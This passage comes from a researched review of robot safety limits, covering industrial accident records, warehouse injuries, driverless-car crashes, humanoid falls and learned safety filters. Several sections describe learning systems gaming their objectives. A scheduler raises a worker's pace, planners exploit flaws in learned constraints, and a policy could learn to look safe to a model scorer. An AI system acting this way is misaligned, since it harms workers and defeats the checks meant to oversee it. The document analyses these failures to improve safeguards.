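OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a 1994 case in which a worker bending over a wheel apparently activated the robot with the controls he was holding. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a worker who, while troubleshooting a laser in 2019, entered a machine and closed the interlocked door, and was then injured by the robot arm. OSHA's *Employee killed when burned by robotic hot metal pourer* describes a visit to a foundry in 1996. The pouring robot stopped, and while the visitors' escort went to find out why, adjusting a switch about 20 feet away restarted it. A ladle of aluminium at 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit pinned one of the visitors against a mould, a danger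 that limits on motion would not distinguish from that of an empty ladle.

### The rule that would have worked

Lockout is the standard protection for maintenance. Before going in, the worker cuts the machine's power and puts a personal lock on the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. This would be simple to write as a constraint for a learner, with a cost of 1 on any step when the machine has power and a person is inside. The constraint would need reliable information about whether anyone is inside, but it would not require a theory of injury or a choice of speed or force limits.

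Lockout does not protect workers when people skip it. In June 2016 a 20-year-old worker at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Alabama, entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault after the line had stopped. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to OSHA findings reported by Claims Journal (2016). The company pleaded guilty in 2020 and had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution. The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023) quotes an OSHA official who said that the employer "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production". Here an organisation, rather than an algorithm, put output ahead of a good safety rule and failed to enforce it.

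Michigan State University's *Case 318* reports that the regulator had cited the firm for failures in its lockout procedures and training before a transfer robot's clamp killed a 38-year-old technician. The line stopped often and someone had to go in each time, which made lockout both more necessary and more burdensome.

Training environments omit this situation. In the benchmark tasks, the robot is already running when the episode begins, and nobody comes in to repair it. A policy could therefore have a cost of zero in all of them without ever encountering the circumstances in which so many of these workers died.

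### Half of the table is missing

Accident records cover only events in which somebody got hurt. They can include injuries that occurred with or without a constraint violation, but not violations that hurt nobody or uneventful shifts. They generally omit near misses too.

Without those, it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about a limit. Suppose that nine out of ten deaths happen while the robot is under its speed cap. That sounds damning. But if robots spend 99.9 per cent of their working hours under the cap, the risk per hour above it, relative to the risk below it, is

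$$\frac{0.1/0.001}{0.9/0.999}=111$$

Exceeding the cap would then be 111 times as dangerous as ordinary running, even though most of the deaths happened at speeds the cap allows. To tell which situation holds, we need to know how many hours robots spend near people at each speed, and hardly anyone records that.

The lack of exposure data also makes trends hard to interpret. The deaths Layne counted stayed roughly level, at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed that trend, the risk per robot fell a good deal, but Layne's data aren't enough to confirm this.

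Injury counts from different places are also hard to compare. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, with 27 to 49 a year. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, about 54 a year, in a state with far fewer robots than South Korea. Most of the Ohio claims were minor, so the difference probably reflects what each system records rather than how dangerous the robots are.

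Accident reports also overrepresent failures, because a fence that keeps people out all year produces no reports. The five accidents above can therefore show that a limit is incomplete, but not that it is useless.

Most of the deaths in Layne's study appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which repeat movements that a person has programmed. The deaths are therefore evidence about how well limits track harm when no learner is searching for the highest-reward behaviour those limits allow. In 1984 NIOSH was already advising workers who see a robot repeating a motion not to "assume that it will continue to repeat only that motion". A policy that reacts to its surroundings might detect the worker, but its movements would presumably be harder still to predict.

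### Injuries without a moving robot

The Ohio claims extend the picture to ordinary injuries. In 85 per cent of them the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Suresh and colleagues sorted the claims by the kind of event:

| Event | Share of claims | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects and equipment | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Overexertion and bodily reaction | 20.6% | 27.1% |
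| Falls, slips and trips | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| Exposure to harmful substances or environments | 8.6% | 0.9% |

Overexertion here means strains from lifting robot components, pushing equipment, or repeatedly loading and unloading parts. Limiting the robot's speed or joints would not affect most of these injuries. The contact category also includes 165 claims in which the worker bumped into something. Claims in which an object struck or caught the worker make up about 41 per cent of the total, so limits on robot motion could have prevented at most roughly that share.

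In at least 202 claims the robot had no power at the time. For a third of the claims the description doesn't settle the matter, but among those where it does, the robot was off in 28 per cent. (The cost figures are less solid, because a few cases dominate them. Five falls in the construction industry account for more than half the cost of all the falls.)

Even a small movement can injure someone. In one of the claims, an employee working on an automated vehicle reached underneath it for a safety switch, and the wheel turned and ran over his hand.

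### When robots set the pace

Speed caps are even less relevant to one kind of harm in warehouses. In many Amazon warehouses, mobile robots carry shelves to workers, who stand in one place and pick out items. This removes much of the walking, along with the pauses it gave workers.

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries across more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and a sharp rise in less serious ones, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) includes broken bones and traumatic falls among the severe injuries. Whether automation made the work safer therefore depends on which injuries one counts.

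Another comparison suggests the opposite, even for serious injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, which found that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, a rate more than 54 per cent higher than at its other sites. Both findings can be right if "serious" includes strains that keep someone off work and "severe" mostly excludes them. The robotic sites may also differ from the others in size, in the goods they handle or in how managers run them, so this simple comparison of rates is the weaker evidence of how robots affect injuries.

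An internal Amazon study offers evidence that pace itself affects injury risk. During the pandemic, the company temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed targets. The 2020 study, called Project Soteria, found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent. Company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to documents cited in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, and described in ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

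Motion limits don't restrict the pace at which robots make a person work. Suppose a fleet of robots brings a worker one shelf every 12 seconds, which requires 300 picks an hour. Better scheduling cuts the interval to 9 seconds and raises the rate to 400, though no robot has gone any faster, entered a forbidden zone or touched anybody. If a learner controlled the schedule, with picks per hour as its reward and motion limits as its only constraints, nothing would stop it from raising the pace until the worker couldn't keep up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this case, in which the objective omits something people care about. A limit on the work rate would cover it, but only if someone thinks to treat the pace of a person's work as a safety property of the robot.

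Across whole economies, robots may well prevent more injuries than they cause. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reviews studies that link robots to fewer workplace injuries in the United States and Germany, and to fewer compensation claims in South Korea, where claims for permanent disability fell most. But in Norwegian manufacturing, sick leave rose, with muscle and joint problems concentrated among manual workers in routine jobs and injuries among maintenance staff. These findings don't show whether a particular speed cap is well chosen, because a robot can reduce injuries overall by taking over heavy lifting even if its limits do little to protect the people who still work beside it.

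### The car that pulled over

Driverless cars record what they do, so investigators know far more about some of their crashes than about any of the factory accidents. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

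Pulling over was meant to be the safe response, and after a minor collision it usually is, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to others. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for the company, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car's top speed while pulling over was 7.7 miles per hour (3.4 metres per second), well under any ordinary road speed limit.

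A cost on collisions might not have helped either. If the cost is applied once per collision, the dragging adds nothing to it. If it is applied at every step in contact with a person, the total would keep rising until the car reached the kerb, but only in a simulator, where the program has direct data on which objects are touching. On the street, the car had to infer contact from its sensors, and it did so incorrectly. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay in place after a crash like this.

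Staying put can be the wrong response, as it was for the 1984 robot, which went on pressing. A safe response depends on where the person is, which a fixed rule such as "stop" or "clear the lane" does not take into account.

### Seventeen miles an hour

The dispute in a more recent case is about speed. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, and that its model estimated an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A car moving at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6.

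NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the time and place. Waymo's comparison appears to hold the approach speed fixed and change only the driver's reactions, but a careful human might have approached more slowly.

How much that would matter follows from the physics of braking. With steady braking over a given distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount. From 17 to 6 the fall is 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that approaches at speed v and brakes just as hard over the same distance makes contact at

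$$v_{\text{contact}}=\sqrt{v^2-253}$$

| Approach speed (mph) | Speed at contact (mph) |
|---|---|
| 15.9 or less | No contact |
| 17 | 6 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 25 | 19 |

On these assumptions, approaching about 1 mile per hour slower would have avoided the collision, and approaching 3 miles per hour faster would have doubled the speed of impact. The calculation leaves out the child's movement and the extra distance a faster car travels before its brakes act. It also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have known where the child would appear. But it shows why a single speed cap for a street is an imprecise stand-in for harm. The safe speed beside a row of parked cars outside a school depends on how far the driver can see past them, and it can change within a few metres.

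### Machines that fall when they stop

Cutting the power to most of the machines in this section at least keeps them from doing further harm. Brakes hold a factory arm in place, and a forklift stays where it is. But a two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

The energies involved dwarf those that a walking-speed cap controls. Take an imaginary humanoid of 60 kilograms that walks at 0.5 metres per second, the cap on the real H1. Its kinetic energy is 7.5 joules. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

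$$mgh = 60\times 9.81\times 0.8 \approx 470\ \text{joules}$$

which is more than 60 times as much. If it topples stiffly, like a pole 1.7 metres tall, its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second. The robot may have been standing still when it began to fall, fully within its speed cap.

Agility Robotics, an American company that makes humanoids for warehouse work, addresses the danger of falls in its September 2026 humanoid, which lowers itself when people come near so that it has less height to fall from. If the imaginary robot crouched so that its centre of mass could drop by only 0.3 metres, a fall would release about 180 joules. That is much less than 470 joules, but still a lot of energy to land on someone's foot.

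The crouch takes time, so the robot must begin it before a person gets too close. If lowering took two seconds and a person approached at 1.6 metres per second, the robot would have to start when the person was at least 3.2 metres away, before allowing for any delay in detecting them. Existing standards for industrial robots were developed around machines that can be stopped safely by cutting their power. ISO, the international standards body, is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

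A rule of this kind would also be a new sort of constraint for a learner, since it links posture to the distance of the nearest person. Each crouch would interrupt the work, so training that rewards moving boxes would favor staying just outside the distance that triggers a crouch. Whether that is safe depends on whether the designers chose the distance for a robot that passes people occasionally or for one that works just beyond that distance all day.

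## Comparisons with constraints learned from people or stated in language

A robot can pour boiling water over someone's hand while staying under its speed cap, within its joint limits and outside every forbidden zone. A better limit for this kind of harm is hard to write by hand, so researchers have tried to derive constraints from expert behaviour, images labelled by people, and rules in ordinary language. Their experiments give some idea of what simple limits miss, although few included one for comparison.

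### What experts never do

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers constraints from recordings of experts doing a task whose reward is known. If some behaviour would have earned more reward but no expert did it, the algorithm treats it as forbidden. For example, the robot that has to cross 10 metres of floor with a forbidden disc in the middle would have a shorter route straight across. Every expert goes round, so the algorithm infers that the middle is forbidden.

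The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Start with no constraint and train a policy for reward alone. It drives straight across.
2. Train a classifier to tell the states this policy visits from the states the experts visit. It marks the middle of the floor.
3. Forbid the marked states, retrain the policy and compare again. If the new policy cuts a corner that the experts don't, the classifier marks the corner too.

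*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) writes the second step as

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\ \big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big]$$

where π is the current policy, π_E is the expert's, and J_c is the total cost under a candidate cost function c. The chosen cost function is the one that penalises the learner most relative to the expert.

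More than one constraint usually fits the recordings. The experts never enter the disc, so their routes don't show whether all of it is dangerous or only a ring around its edge. Either constraint would keep a robot out of the middle, because it can't get there without crossing the ring. The recordings also don't show whether a far corner of the room is dangerous if nobody had a reason to go there.

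Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that a similar ambiguity affects every set of safe demonstrations. Suppose a car is heading for a long wall at 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall, it has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. It is already in the *backward reachable tube*, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including failure itself. Entering the tube guarantees a crash, and every crash is inside the tube, so an expert who avoids one also avoids the other. "Don't hit the wall" and "stay out of the tube" therefore have the same best policies, and a learner cannot tell from safe demonstrations, however many it sees, which constraint the expert was following.

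The algorithm learns the tube because the tube is the set of states that no expert visits. Qadri and colleagues proved this for an idealised solver, and in simulation they found that the learned constraint roughly matched the tube they had computed directly.

The tube improves on a hazard circle in one way, because it can account for speed and heading as well as position. But it also depends on the car's brakes. A second car that brakes twice as hard can stop from the same speed in 5 metres, and a constraint learned from the first car would keep it out of states it could handle safely. As Qadri and colleagues point out, constraints learned on a sluggish robot make an agile one overcautious, so moving a constraint between robots can add false alarms even if every demonstration was perfect.

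### Recovering a hidden limit

Many older algorithms of this kind need trial and error, or recordings of unsafe behaviour, to find the forbidden region. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. They first train a network on these to predict how the robot moves. Then they take a short stretch of a demonstration, change the actions slightly at random, and use the network to predict the result. If the altered version earns more reward, including estimated future reward, they treat it as a violation, since an expert already doing as well as the rules allow could only do better by breaking one. A second network learns to mark the states in these violations as forbidden and the expert's states as allowed.

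In four simulated mazes, the regions this method marked as forbidden had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method, ICSDICE. Overlap here is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them. If the true and learned regions were the same size, a method with an overlap of 0.71 would miss about 17 per cent of the forbidden floor and wrongly mark an equal area of safe floor as forbidden.

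Zhang and colleagues then had a planner find the shortest route to a goal through whatever each method had marked as safe. These are the results for the maze with a round obstacle:

| Constraint given to the planner | Steps that broke the true constraint | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0% | −48.5 |
| Learned from safe demonstrations only | 8.0% | −48.3 |
| ICSDICE | 14.0% | −47.1 |
| SMODICE, an imitation method adapted for the purpose | 18.1% | −46.4 |

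The planner earned more reward with each of the learned constraints than with the true one, and it earned the most with the one it violated most. If a learned constraint fails to rule out a forbidden shortcut, a planner that looks for the shortest route will find it. The differences in reward are small, and the result comes from a planner rather than a trained policy, but it is fairly direct evidence that optimisation exploits the errors in a learned constraint.

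The new method also did better than ICSDICE on simulated legged robots. A four-legged robot trained with the new method's constraint was in violation for 15 of 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for ICSDICE, and earned slightly more reward.

These experiments don't show that learned constraints track harm better than simple ones, because the hidden constraints were themselves simple, including obstacles and limits on position. In one test, a robot was not allowed to go further back than −3 on a line, and the algorithm was given the form of this rule but not the number. For the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues' method put the limit at −2.05, which forbids almost a unit of safe ground, while ICSDICE put it at −3.99, which allows the robot almost a unit past the true limit.

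The approach could help more where people follow unwritten rules. If operators slow down near other people without being told to, their recordings reflect a constraint that the speed cap leaves out. But inferring that constraint correctly depends on knowing what the operators wanted. If the algorithm assumes they only wanted to cover distance, and some drove slowly because they were carrying coffee, it will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming a single type of expert with a fully known reward, and tries to separate the constraints everyone shares from the preferences of particular groups.

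### Spills and falling objects

Other researchers ask people to label the harm itself. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. It is hard to write a formula for when a soft bag will spill, but anyone can see in a photograph that it has. Their *latent safety filter* has four parts:

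1. A *world model*, trained on recordings of the robot, compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that list will change after each action.
2. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled, gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if something has already spilled.
3. A third network estimates the lowest score the robot will reach if it does its best from now on.
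4. At each step, the filter checks the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the estimate there is too low, a backup policy trained to avoid failure takes over.

The third part approximates the equation

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. Suppose a block is leaning but hasn't fallen, so its score is 2, and whatever the robot does next, the score will drop to −1 or lower. Then V is the smaller of 2 and −1, which is −1, and it is already too late. In one recorded sequence from a simulated task, two blocks were lying flat at step 28, but V had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. V marks out a backward reachable tube, this time computed from a labelled failure instead of inferred from experts.

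In that task the robot had to pick up a block wedged between two others without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a minimum-distance rule would have made the task impossible. At least one block fell in 36 per cent of 50 runs without a filter, and in 20 per cent with it. Another filter, based on the probability of a violation, reduced this to 22 per cent, but only at a setting where the robot failed to finish the task 70 per cent of the time.

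With the real bag, a policy trained on bad habits spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 runs, and a single sweet fell out in 3 of those. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so there was little sign of false alarms.

Nakamura and colleagues didn't test a speed cap on the bag. Their filter blocked a sharp lift by the closed end, slowed a sideways swing, and did not alter a lift by the open end. A cap would have slowed all three alike, and presumably would not have stopped the bag from emptying when it was lifted by the closed end and hung upside down.

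The filter works only for the physics it has learned. It still worked when the same bag came in new colours, but it didn't prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer.

### Harms the camera can't see

A label doesn't help if the sensors can't detect the danger. In Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before it overheats. The safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary camera, and in none when a thermal camera was added.

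The label for overheating was itself a simple limit, an average thermal camera reading equivalent to 72 degrees Celsius. If a robot has a thermometer, somebody can write that constraint in one line, setting the limit a few degrees lower to allow for heat still in the pan. The simple limit would do well here because it applies directly to temperature, which the learned filter did badly at estimating from a picture.

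The second experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how many false alarms a filter can add when it has to guess. The robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty. They set each filter's threshold so that it should let through about 12 per cent of spills, and ran 50 trials of each kind:

| Filter | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: filter blocked a harmless pour |
|---|---|---|
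| Camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 14% | 40% |

They did not test a fixed tilt limit, but part of the result is easy to work out. They counted an empty bottle as poured once it tilted past 23 degrees, close to the tilt at which full bottles spilled. A fixed limit of 23 degrees would therefore have blocked every harmless pour and probably prevented most of the spills. The camera-only filter protects somewhat less than that limit would and allows only 18 per cent of the harmless pours, while the filter with a touch sensor allows 60 per cent.

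### How many safe actions a filter refuses

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison with simple limits. In a simulated maze, a planner steers a ball to a goal past walls and one block, which is placed randomly each time. The ball's sensors measure its position and speed, but only the camera can show where the block is. An action counts as a hazard if the ball hits something during it or while braking afterwards.

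They trained the same small classifier on different inputs and set each threshold to let through a chosen share of hazards. The table gives the share of safe actions that each filter then refused:

| What the filter reads | 0.2% of hazards let through | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed only | 84% | 56% | 8% |
| The planner's world model | 67% | 30% | 4% |
| A separate image network trained on safety labels | 28% | 16% | 4% |

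The classifier in the first row uses only position and speed, as a speed cap and a fixed forbidden zone do, but it could combine them in any way, so it gives a generous estimate of how well a simple limit could do. At the 2 per cent setting it blocked more than half of all safe actions, over three times as many as the best filter. The camera gives almost no advantage when the designer tolerates a fifth of the hazards.

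Some of the false alarms come from the classifier rather than from missing information. Even when given the block's exact position, the same classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions at the 2 per cent setting.

Mootz and colleagues also found that a low overall miss rate can hide a high rate for one type of hazard. The filter that used the planner's world model missed about 2 per cent of all hazards, as designed, but 15 per cent of those caused by the block. The world model had been trained to predict motion, and its latent state omitted the block almost entirely. The filter that used the separate image network missed 3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block.

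### What happens when something optimises against the filter

With the best filter, the planner in the maze reached the goal in 72 per cent of the episodes where that was possible, the same rate as with no filter. Collisions with walls fell from 37 to 6 per cent of all episodes, and collisions with the block from 11 to 1 per cent. But the 2 per cent guarantee doesn't cover actions that a planner selects, because the thresholds come from random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

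The backup policy is another source of error. It is also optimised, and because it learns from the world model's predictions, it can exploit their mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that predicted the robot would jump straight from a failure to a safe state in a situation unlike its training data. A policy optimised to escape failure will choose that jump, and the filter will rate the situation as safe. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) describe a related fault in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, where safety estimates based only on the backup policy's own experience are inaccurate for the actions the task policy proposes, which are the ones the filter has to judge.

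The usual remedy for inaccurate predictions is to make them more pessimistic. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and assumes the worst case within a margin that widens when the predictions have been poor. This should reduce missed harm, but a wider margin also leads to more refusals.

### Rules in ordinary language

A limit on distance or speed can't express the rule that a robot shouldn't serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. With a large model that handles text and images, a designer can state the rule in words and ask the model whether an action breaks it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called ASIMOV to test how well this works. The model receives a list of rules, an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, such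 as to leave a kitchen with the stove on, and has to decide whether the instruction breaks the rules.

The team at Google DeepMind generated the rules and many of the test cases from hospital injury reports and from ordinary scenes that an image model had made more dangerous. An automatic process then searched for situations in which the rules gave the wrong answer and revised them. This raised one set's agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best set reached 84.3 per cent, which still leaves the model and people disagreeing on roughly one judgement in six. The agreement rate counts a missed danger and a needless refusal equally, though they would have very different consequences in a kitchen.

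Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark six months later in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, and found that the best models of September 2025 could name the most likely injury in a written scenario 92 per cent of the time on average. The models were worse at judging actions, with a best accuracy of 74 per cent on whether an action would raise or lower the risk and 66 per cent on how severe the remaining risk would be. Some models also did much worse with videos than with text.

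The most relevant new part gives the model a simple physical limit in words. For example, the model is told that a robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, and has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift. The models broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Newer models may well do better, and Jindal and colleagues improved the results with extra training. But a force sensor in the wrist can detect an overload as soon as the robot starts to lift, without identifying the object.

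In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the model that plans a robot's work and hands individual movements to a second model. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Parada calls the newest planning model the company's safest robotics model on tests of following constraints and noticing people nearby, but gives no rates for missed dangers or needless refusals.

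### Training robot models under constraints

ASIMOV mostly tests judgement and does not train a model against the judge. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, trains a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements, under constraints. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how the designers define what counts as unsafe, create situations that provoke it, assign a cost to each kind of unsafe behaviour, and train the model to maximise reward with a separate limit on each cost. This has the same form as the CMDP, but the costs concern objects and scenes instead of speed.

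*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this kind of training tends to leave either some violations or too much caution. Its method learns to estimate which situations are still recoverable. The policy optimises reward within this recoverable region and concentrates on recovery near its edge. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, its total safety cost was 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. Safety and success can therefore improve together, at least when the original training method is imperfect.

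The safety figure is measured in costs, so it has the weakness of any benchmark cost. Instead of writing costs by hand, as Osei did for the cleaning robot, ShieldVLA has a vision-language model score the robot's behaviour against a list of criteria, and uses those scores to help train the policy. This adds a new weakness, because a policy could learn to look safe to the scorer, much as the robotic claw learned to look as if it was holding an object.

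*SafeDojo* (2026) trains against future costs predicted by a video model. Its baselines include a control barrier function, a filter that keeps the robot on the safe side of an explicit boundary. Few papers in this literature make such a comparison, and most compare one learned method with another.

### The case for keeping simple limits

Engineers can check a simple limit without trusting a neural network. Suppose a robot drives towards a fixed barrier at distance x and can always slow down by at least b metres per second each second. Ignoring its reaction time, it can stop before the barrier as long as

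$$v\le\sqrt{2bx}$$

With b = 2, the speed limit is 1.4 metres per second at half a metre and 0.6 at ten centimetres. A controller can enforce this limit at every step, whatever the learned policy proposes, and an inspector can test the brakes. The limit is also the exact edge of this robot's backward reachable tube, which the learned methods approximate from demonstrations or images, so there is no reason to learn it where the physics is this well known.

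*When World Models Lie* notes that classical safety filters can have formal guarantees when the designer knows how the robot moves and what counts as failure. Nakamura and colleagues concede that their latent filter has no such guarantees, because the world model, the classifier and the value estimate can all be wrong.

Statistical guarantees are possible for learned filters, but they require examples of failure. The theorem that Mootz and colleagues use needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards to support a miss rate of δ:

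| Miss rate to guarantee | Recorded hazards needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |

Researchers can spill sweets 49 times to test a learned constraint, but they can't repeatedly crush people's hands to test one. The same problem arises in training, since the filter for the bag learned partly from 150 deliberate spills. Learned constraints therefore suit harms that are easy to repeat or simulate. For rare and severe harms, a limit based on measured force or energy is much easier to justify, and industrial standards already specify such limits.

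Passing a benchmark doesn't replace this sort of evidence. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a whole machine or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

Designers can also combine explicit limits with learned safeguards. *VLSA* (2025) objects that methods like SafeVLA leave safety to a model's probabilistic output, and adds a layer of explicit constraints that acts at run time and needs no training. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Gemini Robotics already combines the two approaches in one function, in which a learned model detects people and the robot stops if someone comes too close.

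Layering safeguards helps only if they fail in different situations. A slow arm pressing on a hand that the camera can't see would get past both a speed cap and an image filter, so a force limit is needed too. False alarms also accumulate, because an action goes ahead only if every layer allows it. If a learned filter refuses 16 per cent of safe actions and a speed cap refuses 5 per cent of the rest, the robot loses about 20 per cent of its safe actions. A designer who trusts the learned layer to prevent spills and bruises could reduce that loss by setting the simple limit at the threshold for serious injury, where it would rarely interfere.
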